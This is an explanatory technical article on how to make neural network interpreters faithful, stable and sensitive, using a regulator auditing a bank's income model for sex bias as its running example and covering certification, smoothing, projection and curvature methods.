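# Designing neural network interpreters that stay true to how the network decides

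## What it means for an interpreter to track a network's decisions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Its developers design a training process that adjusts those settings until the outputs are good enough. They do not write the rules the network uses to produce an output, and they almost never know what those rules are. An interpreter is a method that takes a network, often together with one input, and returns an account of how the network produces its output. People use these accounts for debugging, scientific study and legal oversight. An account can fail to match the computation it describes, either by accident or because somebody has altered the network or its inputs.

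### The network, the gradient and the regulator

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a loan applicant earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, a common task in fairness research. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses two public datasets of this kind in its experiments, with sex as the protected attribute. *FairCompass* (2023) walks through an audit of a small two-layer income network for a lender.

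The network receives the applicant's record as a list of numbers $x$, such as age, years of schooling, weekly hours and codes for occupation. In a typical design, each unit in the first layer multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The second layer combines these outputs into a score between 0 and 1. The weights and constants are the parameters, written $\theta$, and are fixed after training. Activations are the units' outputs for a given applicant, so they vary between applicants. The whole network is a function $f_\theta(x)$. Language models are much larger and take tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, but the same terms apply.

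The gradient of the score with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each number in the record. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. A larger change can have a different effect. For example, if a unit's sum is well below zero, a small change in the record leaves its output at zero, so the slope through it is zero, but a large enough change might switch the unit on.

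An interpreter is a function, $E = I(x, f_\theta)$, where $E$ is the explanation. Either of its arguments, the input $x$ or the network $f_\theta$, can change.

A regulator has to decide whether the bank's model relies on race or sex. In the *FairCompass* scenario, US law forbids lending bias by race, sex, marital status and age. The regulator gets only the finished model. She can run it on any record and look at every activation, but she did not watch the training and has no reference model, meaning an earlier or trusted version to compare it with. Many auditors have less access. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) deals with models that an outsider can only query. Checking that the sex column is missing would not help the regulator much. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) starts from the observation that a model's answers can depend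 on inputs correlated with race even when the model isn't given anyone's race.

### Four kinds of interpreter

She could begin with a heatmap (also called feature attribution or a saliency map), which scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. The simplest version takes the size of each slope in the gradient. For one applicant, it might give weekly hours 0.6, schooling 0.3 and sex 0.0. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal computations, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a heatmap identifies influential inputs but doesn't show how the network processes them.

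A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to whoever proposes it, carries out some behaviour. In the standard small example, two components of a language model continue a repeated sequence. The model has received the tokens A B C A B and has to predict the next one. The first component copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. The second, later component, working at the final B, gives most weight to the position holding that information and raises the probability of C.

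Single units are often hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary, which has more entries than the layer has units. An analyst might find one feature that is active on text about women and another on text about nursing, and check how often the two occur together. The rewriting loses some of the information in the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model's prediction error rose to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

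Activation readers turn activations into features or text that a person or an AI agent can read. In Patchscopes, one such method, the researcher gives a language model a short list of words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The list ends in a question mark, and the researcher replaces the activation there with one taken from another text. If the model continues the pattern, the word it produces describes what that activation held.

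### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that earlier papers had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be worse than no explanation.

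Jacovi and Goldberg also give a thought experiment to show why usefulness is a poor test of faithfulness. Imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight content words and distrust the others, and they would make better decisions even though every highlighted word is random. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out using human ratings of explanations as evidence of faithfulness (people who could judge it would already understand the model) and comparing explanations with the reasons people think the model ought to have. The last point matters for the regulator because everybody at the bank hopes to see a chart that credits schooling and hours, and such a chart would look just as reassuring if it were wrong.

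Strict faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation that is shorter than the computation leaves something out, so somebody will always find an input on which the two give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want degrees of faithfulness, stated for particular models, tasks or regions of the input. This is sensible but awkward for an auditor. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. If the bank's model uses sex at all, it could do so in the part the circuit does not explain.

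### Two basic errors

An interpreter can go wrong in two opposite directions when something changes.

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input or network changes in ways that leave the computation nearly the same. A heatmap that multiplies each slope by the value of the field can fail this test. Suppose the bank starts recording age as years since eighteen and adjusts one constant in each first-layer unit to compensate. Every later activation and every network score stays the same, but the heatmap now gives age a smaller value for a forty-year-old because it multiplies the slope by 22 instead of 40.

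An explanation can also stay the same when the computation changes. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the new one relies on marital status, but the interpreter returns the old chart. The interpreter lacks sensitivity, the property that an explanation changes when the computation changes. Both errors occur in practice. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that some heatmap methods barely respond to the network's parameters, and other work in which heatmaps respond to input transformations that have no effect on the model.

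Stability and sensitivity are each easy to achieve alone. An interpreter that always returns "schooling" is perfectly stable, and one that prints a checksum of the network's parameters is about as sensitive as possible. A designer has to show both properties on the same networks, which requires a way to tell whether the computation changed.

A network's outputs are not a good enough stand-in for how it decides. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, though they left open whether this is true. Under this assumption, an interpreter is unfaithful if it explains two models with the same predictions differently. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes it as given that models with identical behaviour may have radically different mechanisms,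 and the survey by Barez and colleagues agrees. If so, a new explanation for unchanged outputs might be an error or a correct report of a new mechanism. Heo, Joo and Moon found in 2019 that heatmaps can change while accuracy barely does, but one cannot tell from the accuracy figures which of these had happened.

### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose that in the bank's test records every man works full time and every woman part time. Network A computes its score from the sex field alone, and network B from the hours field alone. They give the same output on every test record, so they have the same accuracy and make the same mistakes, but "the model relies on hours" is true only of B. To tell them apart, the regulator needs a record that the test data lacks, such as a woman who works full time. The regulator can create one by changing the sex field of an existing record,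 then run the model again. This is the simplest example of an intervention, which means replacing or removing part of a network's input or activations and measuring the effect on the output.

The same problem arises with messier, real data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes sets of predictors that have nearly equal error on held-out data but may behave very differently on other kinds of data. Ordinary training and testing give no basis for choosing among them. Sharkey and colleagues recount that image models have recognised elephants by the texture of their hide and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

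The same ambiguity can affect the explanation of a single unit. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to pick a gender for the doctor. One unit drives the choice of the masculine article. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, "this unit detects doctors" and "this unit detects men" fit the data equally well. If the unit detects doctors, the model infers gender from profession, which is the bias an auditor is looking for, but if it detects men, the model only expresses a gender that the text supplies.

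A model may not use every shortcut available to it. In a popular test of whether one sentence follows from another, models could often answer correctly when given only one of the two sentences. But Lee and colleagues report a 2022 result by Srikanth and Rudinger showing that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on this shortcut.

The regulator can print every multiplication the network performs, but she needs a correct account short enough to use, and most networks have no known correct account to check a proposed one against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead use proxies for faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. There may not even be a single right account. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations of one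 behaviour can pass strict causal tests, each predicting the behaviour while positing a different algorithm or a different location for it. One pragmatic response is to accept several explanations if they serve the purpose. Whether they serve the regulator's purpose depends on where they disagree. If sex affects the score in every explanation that passes the tests, she can ignore differences over how it does so, but if it affects the score in only some of them, she has no finding yet.

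Researchers can mark an interpreter's explanation right or wrong only when they know the network's mechanism because people built or trained it in. For instance, they can translate a short program into parameters that carry it out exactly, then check the explanation against the program. They can't do this for the bank's model because its mechanism is unknown.

### What researchers now ask of a claim

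Sharkey and colleagues treat every description of a network's parts as a hypothesis, and complain that the field has regularly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They say that understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. This is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's rejection of a similar-sounding usefulness test. If editing a component produces the change that an explanation predicted, that is evidence about the network, whereas a user who does better with a chart may only be responding to how the chart looks.

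Lee and colleagues require a claim to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs find the same mechanism and the interpretation holds on inputs unlike the training data. It is predictive if it gives expectations about cases that nobody has yet examined.

Suppose the regulator's analyst claims that unit 17 encodes sex and lowers women's scores. If he replaces that unit's activation with its average over all applicants, women's scores should rise. If they don't, the claim is doubtful. Running the interpreter again on other applicants should also identify unit 17, and he should be able to predict which applicants from another state will get lower scores because of unit 17. As a random control, he can run the same interpreter after replacing the trained network, or part of the interpreter, with random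 values. If he still finds an equally convincing "sex unit", the original finding is weak evidence for his claim.

Prediction matters most of the three demands. Lee and colleagues argue that both readings of the translation unit can meet the first two, and that only their different predictions for new inputs can decide between them. They also rate four families of methods, including attention maps (the weights a language model gives to earlier tokens), probes (small classifiers that predict a property from activations) and concept bottlenecks (networks that must route their decisions through concepts chosen by experts).

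| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family passes on all three. The ratings are judgements in a position paper and no common experiment supports them, so readers could dispute individual ones.

Other proposals concern what researchers should publish. *Position* (2026), which audits ten interpretability papers, recommends that researchers disclose the assumptions they use to draw a causal claim from an experiment. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines. One of its example goals is for laboratories to state each claim as a set of components, connections, interventions and measured outcomes, in a form that lets other people's software recompute the scores. Under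 the guidelines, researchers who cannot carry out a required check would estimate how uncertain the claim is. A regulator could use such a report even if much of it were marked uncertain, because she would know which of the bank's assurances nobody had tested.

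## Definitions and guarantees of stability

If the bank tells the regulator that its heatmaps are stable, she needs to know how much an explanation may change and which pairs of records the claim covers. Researchers answer these questions differently, sometimes using the same name for different definitions. In *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods under deliberate interference, Noppel and Wressnegger collected the definitions and worked out which ones imply others.

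### Three demands, four sets of inputs

For a fixed network, $I(x)$ is the explanation of its output on input $x$, $d_X$ is the distance between two inputs, and $d_I$ is the distance between two explanations. Each definition of stability imposes one of three conditions on a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$.

| Demand | Formula |
|---|---|
| Bounded difference | $d_I(I(x), I(x')) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Lipschitz continuity | $d_I(I(x), I(x')) \le K\,d_X(x, x')$ |
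| Exact equality | $I(x) = I(x')$ |

The designer chooses $\varepsilon$ and $K$. Noppel and Wressnegger also let the designer multiply one explanation by any positive number before comparing it with another, because only the relative sizes of the scores matter. The formulas above assume the explanations are already on a common scale.

The requirement can apply to all pairs of inputs, only nearby pairs ($d_X(x, x') \le \delta$), only pairs with the same predicted class, or only nearby pairs with the same predicted class. This makes twelve definitions. The same-class restriction exists because explanations of different predictions answer different questions. If the network predicts a high income for one applicant and a low income for a similar applicant, "why high?" and "why low?" may well have different answers. A designer can also apply any of these definitions around a single input, fixing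 $x$ and varying only $x'$.

The names for these definitions are used inconsistently. One group used "attributional robustness" to mean Lipschitz continuity around an input, while others used it to mean a bounded difference between nearby inputs with the same prediction.

### Which definition implies which

Exact equality is the strongest requirement because any interpreter that meets it also meets the other two. Lipschitz continuity guarantees a bounded difference once the designer limits the distance between inputs, since inputs at most $\delta$ apart have explanations that differ by at most $K\delta$. For example, if $K = 2$ and records are at most 0.1 apart, their explanations differ by at most $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.

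The converse does not hold. An interpreter whose explanations never differ by more than 0.2 could still give explanations that differ by the full 0.2 for two records 0.001 apart. That would require $K$ to be at least 200, and the same difference between closer records would require a larger $K$.

A stability bound that holds for a set of pairs of records also holds for any subset of those pairs. Sometimes a bound on nearby pairs also implies the same bound on distant ones. Suppose the Lipschitz bound holds with $K = 2$ for all pairs up to 0.1 apart, and two records are 0.35 apart. If we place intermediate records on the straight line between them, each less than 0.1 from the next, the changes in the explanation along the line add up to at most $2 \times 0.35 = 0.7$, which is the limit Lipschitz continuity sets for the distant pair.

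This argument works only if the intermediate records exist, and no record lies halfway between the occupation codes for a nurse and a welder. It also fails under the same-class restriction, because the line between two records may pass through records with the other prediction, and it fails if the guarantee holds only around one input.

Requiring nearby inputs to have exactly the same explanation is a poor general definition of stability. If small steps connect every input to every other, the interpreter must give the same explanation for all of them. The requirement is useful mainly around a particular input.

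### When stability works against the auditor

Noppel and Wressnegger found that different kinds of interference call for conflicting definitions of stability. If someone alters a record to change the explanation but not the prediction, a definition restricted to one class is enough to rule this out. If the alteration changes both, the designer has to drop the restriction and require stable explanations for all nearby records.

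Now suppose the alteration changes the prediction from low income to high, and the attacker who made it wants the explanation to stay the same. The explanation should change with the prediction, but an interpreter that satisfies the unrestricted definition keeps it nearly the same and so helps hide the alteration. The designer could require explanations to change by some minimum amount whenever the predicted class changes. But even a meaningless explanation would satisfy that rule if it were different enough, which suits an attacker who wants to disturb both outputs. The survey leaves open how far these requirements conflict.

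A change of class is an unreliable sign that the network's computation has changed. If a bank's cut-off is 0.5, two applicants with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 get different decisions, although the network may have treated them almost identically. Nearly equal explanations would then be correct, but they would be suspect for two applicants with similar inputs and scores of 0.1 and 0.9.

### The region where a gradient stays constant

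The bank's network is a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network because its hidden units output either their sum or zero. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) used this property to calculate, in four steps, a distance within which the gradient cannot change.

1. Run the network on $x$ and record which units have positive sums and which have negative ones. This record is the activation pattern.
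2. As long as the pattern holds, every unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. The network's output is then a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. Those weights are the gradient, so the gradient is constant too.
3. Find where the pattern breaks. Inside the region, each unit's sum $z_j$ is also linear in the input, so the points at which it would reach zero form a flat surface. The distance from $x$ to that surface is $|z_j|$ divided by the length of the gradient of $z_j$.
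4. Take the smallest distance over all hidden units:

$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j(x) \rVert_2}$$

For example, a unit with a sum of 0.6 and a gradient of length 2 is 0.3 away from switching. A unit with a sum of −0.1 and a gradient of length 0.5 is 0.2 away. If these are the only units, the network's gradient is exactly the same at every input less than 0.2 from $x$. This guarantee applies only around $x$, and the true region may be larger because neighbouring activation patterns can have the same gradient.

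The bank's network also uses a nonlinear function to convert its final sum into a score between 0 and 1. This function multiplies all the slopes by the same positive number, so their relative sizes still stay the same within the region.

The guarantee covers little beyond the plain gradient. A heatmap that multiplies each slope by the value of the field still changes inside the region, because the values change. The method also requires piecewise linear units, so it doesn't apply to networks with smooth activation functions.

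In practice the regions are tiny. For an ordinary four-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the median radius was 0.0006, and the largest among 10,000 test images was 0.0091. No two of those images shared a region. When Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a network to have larger regions, the median rose to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98 per cent. With accuracy one percentage point lower, the median reached 0.0297, but some similar-looking digits, such as a 1 and a 7, then fell into the same region. Each of that network's outputs has the same slopes for both digits, so a heatmap of the slopes for the "7" score would be identical for both.

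The calculation required too much computing power to run on colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels without a cluster of graphics processors. The researchers instead measured how much the gradient changed at sampled points, which provides evidence of stability but doesn't guarantee it.

### Averaging over noise

A weaker requirement is that most of the top-ranked features stay at the top. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves such a guarantee for heatmaps averaged over many noisy copies of the input, a technique called randomised smoothing.

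Any heatmap $h$ whose scores lie between 0 and 1 can be smoothed by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input and averaging the resulting heatmaps over all possible noise, which gives $\bar h$. If the input moves by a small distance, the noisy copies of the old and new inputs still overlap heavily, so no average can change abruptly. The exact limit is that each $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)$ moves by at most $\rho/\sigma$ when the input moves by a distance of at most $\rho$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

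In the worst case, one feature falls by $\rho/\sigma$ on this scale while another rises by the same amount. Their order is therefore safe if they start at least $2\rho/\sigma$ apart. To turn this into a statement about the top $K$ features, write $\bar h_{[i]}$ for the $i$-th largest score. At least $i$ of the top $K$ stay in the top $K$ if

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

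The rank $2K-i$ follows from a counting argument. If fewer than $i$ of the original top $K$ features remained, more than $K-i$ new features would have replaced the others. At least one new feature would have started below rank $2K-i$ and overtaken a feature from the original top $i$, which the inequality rules out.

Suppose $K = 10$ and $i = 8$, the eighth-highest score is 0.9, and the twelfth-highest is 0.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the input moves by at most 0.1, the left side of the inequality is about 0.81. This exceeds 0.6, so at least eight of the top ten features stay in the top ten.

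A real calculation cannot average over all possible noise, so it uses a finite sample, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. With 50 noisy copies, the number that earlier work had suggested, and a probability of 95 per cent, each score for a standard 224-by-224 colour image was uncertain by 0.395, so two features would need scores at least 0.79 apart to certify their order. Levine and colleagues raised the number of copies to 8,192, which cut the uncertainty to 0.031, but the bounds for averaged gradients (SmoothGrad) were still too weak to be useful.

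The method that worked simplifies each heatmap before averaging by setting the largest scores, for instance the top tenth, to 1 and all others to 0. A pixel's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top. This leaves clearer gaps between pixels and gave useful bounds on ImageNet photographs, for changes of length up to 0.03 where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

This guarantee requires no assumptions about the network's structure and applies to any heatmap with bounded scores. It also takes little enough computation to use on large images. But it covers the averaged heatmap, which may differ from the designer's original, and the order of features within the top $K$ can still change.

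### Certifying the prediction instead of the explanation

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "stability" in a different sense. They treat an explanation as a set of features and ask whether the network's prediction stays the same when more features are added. In one example, LIME, an interpreter that fits a simple model to altered copies of an input, selects parts of a photograph. The network still recognises a loggerhead turtle from those parts alone, but predicts a coral reef when three more parts of the photograph are added.

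Let $S$ be the chosen features and $x_S$ the input with everything else masked. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same after adding up to $r$ features, with every allowed addition equally likely:

$$\tau_r = \Pr\left[F(x_{S'}) = F(x_S)\right], \qquad S \subseteq S',\quad |S'| - |S| \le r$$

Here $F$ is the predicted class. To estimate the rate, an auditor draws random additions and counts how many leave the prediction unchanged. Estimating the rate to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence requires 738 draws, regardless of the size of the network or the number of input features. The method works with any interpreter that selects features, and it can distinguish between similar explanations. Jin and colleagues show two explanations of one image that largely overlap but have very different stability rates.

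They also offer a test that takes less computation for the stricter property that no allowed addition ever changes the prediction. If none of 59 randomly drawn additions changes the prediction, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that at most one addition in twenty would. A rare exception could still remain, and a person interfering with the system would look for it.

A high stability rate suggests that the selected features are enough to support the prediction. It does not guarantee that the interpreter would select similar features for a slightly different input, as the definitions in *SoK* require.

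### Changes to the network

The linear-region, smoothing and sampling certificates each apply to one network with fixed parameters. If the bank retrains its model, it must recompute them, and the new certificates won't show whether the explanation changed by the right amount between versions.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, do define stability for a change of network. If $D(f, f')$ measures the difference between two networks, then

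$$D(f, f') < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_I(I(f), I(f')) < \delta$$

They pair it with a matching requirement for sensitivity. Their paper is conceptual, with no experiments and no method for certifying that an interpreter meets either condition.

Schuster and Boge suggest that $D$ can usually compare the networks' output probabilities. But networks A and B from the earlier example, one using only sex and the other only hours, give the same outputs on every test record. $D$ is therefore zero on those records, and the definition would require similar explanations for two networks that decide on different grounds. Schuster and Boge allow that some cases may need a measure that takes architecture into account. These two networks could have the same architecture, however, so to distinguish them $D$ would have to depend on their parameters or activations, or on outputs for records outside the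 test set.

### Agreement between interpreters

With no known correct explanation to compare against, an auditor might run several interpreters and trust what they agree on. Schuster and Boge state this as a criterion. For interpreters $I_1$ and $I_2$,

$$d_I(I_1(x), \varphi(I_2(x))) < \varepsilon$$

where $\varphi$ translates one kind of explanation into the format of the other. Both interpreters must be trying to explain the same thing, such as a single decision. The reasoning comes from experimental science: if methods with different sources of error give the same result, an error in any one of them is a less likely cause.

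Several methods can agree and all be wrong, so Schuster and Boge require each interpreter to show stability and sensitivity on its own before its agreement with others counts. They also require that one interpreter's explanation of a decision not match another's explanation of a very different decision. Common methods often fail to reach even basic agreement. In some of the studies Schuster and Boge cite, LIME rarely agreed with SHAP, which scores each feature by its average contribution across many combinations of features.

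Agreement between interpreters is especially weak evidence when they all use gradients. Suppose the bank's network uses sex through a single unit, whose sum is $0.8s - 0.5$, where $s$ is 0 for one sex and 1 for the other. For an applicant with $s = 0$, the sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs zero and the slope for sex is zero. A heatmap of slopes therefore gives sex no importance, and so does one that multiplies slope by value. A heatmap that averages slopes over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also gives sex no importance, because the unit switches on only when $s$ passes 0.625. Yet changing $s$ from 0 to 1 raises the unit's output from 0 to 0.3 and changes the score.

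The three heatmaps count as roughly one piece of evidence, since each depends on slopes near the same record. Similarly, Noppel and Wressnegger report that deliberate interference aimed at one interpreter generally doesn't carry over to others, but does to some degree within a family of related methods. A regulator would learn more by comparing a gradient heatmap with a method that replaces whole fields.

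### Symmetries the explanation should share

Definitions based on distance have a basic weakness because two inputs can be close together and still lead to different computations. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, instead use pairs of inputs that a network treats alike by design, however far apart they are. For instance, some networks that classify heartbeats give exactly the same output when the recording shifts in time and the part that runs off the end reappears at the start. Such a shift is a symmetry of the network, meaning that $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every shift $g$.

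How an explanation should respond to a shift in the recording depends on its type. A list of influential training examples should stay the same, $I(gx) = I(x)$, which is called invariance. A heatmap should shift with the recording, $I(gx) = gI(x)$, which is called equivariance. To score a heatmap method, Crabbé and van der Schaar compare $I(gx)$ with $gI(x)$ for each symmetry and average the similarities. A score of 1 means the heatmap moves correctly under every symmetry.

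If shifting the input leaves a network's output $f(x)$ unchanged, the plain gradient shifts with the input. A shift only rearranges the numbers in the input, so a permutation matrix $P$ can represent it. Differentiating $f(Px) = f(x)$ gives $P^{\top}\nabla f(Px) = \nabla f(x)$. Because $P^{\top}$ undoes the rearrangement, $\nabla f(Px) = P\nabla f(x)$.

Heatmap methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as a blank image, need a baseline that also stays the same under the symmetry. Gradient SHAP uses a random baseline and failed the test. In one example, shifting a picture of a T-shirt did not change the predicted probability but did change the heatmap. Methods that find influential training examples from the network's loss passed in every case. Those that find them from internal activations passed only when they used a layer with invariant activations.

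If an explanation should be invariant and isn't, the designer can compute it for every symmetric version of the input and average the results. In tests on heartbeats and clothing images, concept-based explanations became steadily more invariant as the average included more versions, and perfectly invariant when it included all of them. Averaging only makes sense if the network itself has the symmetry.

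A heatmap that scores every point equally would pass the symmetry test, as it would any test that measures only stability. The symmetry test also applies only to data with structure that can be transformed, such as images, graphs or time series, and Crabbé and van der Schaar exclude tables like the bank's.

Heatmap scores also dropped substantially for networks that were only approximately symmetric. As one image network trained, its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradient lost equivariance. This is possible because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. In that case the gradient heatmap may accurately show slopes that changed, so an auditor should check that the symmetry is exact before attributing a low score to the interpreter.

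## Methods that make explanations harder to shift

Gradient heatmaps tend to be unstable because training determines a network's outputs on the training records but puts little constraint on its outputs for inputs unlike any record. The slopes in the directions of those inputs are therefore nearly unconstrained, and a gradient heatmap includes them along with the slopes that training did determine.

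If a model has two inputs and $x_1 = x_2$ in every record, the functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ have the same output on all the data. When both inputs are 2, for example, each function gives 2. As with networks A and B, testing on such records can't distinguish the functions, yet their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). Each heatmap is correct for its own function, but which heatmap an auditor sees depends on which function the model learned, and the data don't determine that.

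Real data leave many more directions free. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but photographs of real objects vary in far fewer ways. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes the data as a surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. From any photograph, most directions lead off the surface, and the slopes in those directions dominate the heatmap. The paper proves that two networks can give the same outputs on all the data and still have very different heatmaps.

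Curvature, the rate at which the slopes change as the input moves, is a separate cause of instability. A network with strong curvature can have quite different slopes at two nearly identical inputs. The three functions above have no curvature, so a method that only reduces curvature leaves their heatmaps as different as before.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one input with the average gradient over $n$ noisy copies of it:

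$$\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A ReLU unit with summed input $x$ has a slope of 0 at $x = -0.01$ and 1 at $x = 0.01$, so a tiny change in $x$ changes the heatmap completely. Averaging the slope over noisy copies of $x$ reduces this jump. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 46 per cent of the copies of −0.01 are above zero, as are about 54 per cent of the copies of 0.01, so the average slope rises only from 0.46 to 0.54.

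The averaged heatmap is less exact, since the unit's true slope at −0.01 is 0. With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred network, whose output at each point is the average of the original network's outputs nearby. More noise makes the heatmap more stable but the blurred network less like the original. In a table like the bank's, noise also produces impossible records, such as one with an occupation code of 3.7.

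Each noisy copy needs its own gradient computation. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used 100 copies per image, so each heatmap takes about 100 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Levine and colleagues could not certify useful bounds for averaged gradients, and *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) describes averaged heatmaps as more resistant to changed inputs but not completely safe. Averaging does not help with the three functions, because their slopes are the same at every noisy copy.

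### Projecting onto the data's directions

Anders and colleagues proposed removing the free slopes from the heatmap. At each input, they estimate the directions in which the data vary, then keep only the part of the gradient that lies along them. If $q_1, \dots, q_d$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions, the projected heatmap is

$$\hat h(x) = P\,\nabla f(x), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i q_i^{\top}$$

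In the example with two inputs, the data vary only along the direction (1, 1), and projection replaces both scores with their average. The gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all become (0.5, 0.5). Any two networks that agree everywhere on the data surface also have the same projected gradient there, because their outputs change equally along the surface.

Projection makes the explanation stable, but the explanation no longer shows which input the function uses. Network A uses only sex and network B uses only hours, and the two always go together in the records. If both fields have the same scale, projection gives sex and hours equal scores for both networks, so the regulator can't see that only A uses sex. A projected heatmap describes how the output changes between records like those in the data, so it doesn't show what would happen to a woman who works full time if the data contain no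 such woman.

Projection only mixes the scores of inputs that vary together in the data. In a credit example from Anders and colleagues, tax is always 40 per cent of income. Suppose a model has weights of 0.9 for gender, 0.1 for income and 0 for tax. Projection leaves the gender score at 0.9 and changes the other scores to about 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax. The reliance on gender stays visible because gender varies independently of income and tax.

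An auditor can also look at what projection removes. For the function $x_1$ this is (0.5, −0.5), and for $3x_1 - 2x_2$ it is (2.5, −2.5). A large removed part indicates that the plain heatmap consists mostly of slopes that training did not determine, so it makes sense to report the plain and projected heatmaps together.

Estimating the data's directions is the hard part. For two sets of small grey images, MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it. They then used the directions in which the rebuilt image changes most as the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors,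 and they expect that doing the same for the larger photographs of ImageNet would be difficult and take a lot of computation.

In their tests, networks with nearly the same outputs had similar projected heatmaps, even though their plain heatmaps were very different. The projected heatmaps also looked less noisy, as one would expect if much of a plain heatmap is arbitrary. To use the method, the regulator would need representative records as well as the bank's network, since a skewed sample would give her the wrong directions.

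### Limiting curvature

Averaging and projection change the interpreter. Dombrowski and colleagues instead changed the network so that its slopes vary less between nearby inputs.

The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for input $i$ changes as input $j$ moves. If the input moves from $x$ to $x'$ along a path $\gamma$, adding up the small changes along the way gives the total change in the gradient:

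$$\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) = \int H(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)\,dt$$

Let $\lVert H\rVert_F$ be the square root of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries, and suppose it never exceeds $H^*$ along the path. Then

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\rVert \le H^* L(\gamma)$$

where $L(\gamma)$ is the length of the path. On a straight path with $H^* = 3$, moving the input by 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.3. If the limit on the Hessian holds for all inputs, this is Lipschitz continuity with $K = H^*$, and it covers deliberate changes as well as random ones.

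Dombrowski and colleagues then derived a ceiling on the Hessian from the sizes of the network's weights and the derivatives of its activation function, which is the function each unit applies to its sum. A designer can lower the ceiling by replacing ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, with a smooth function called Softplus:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

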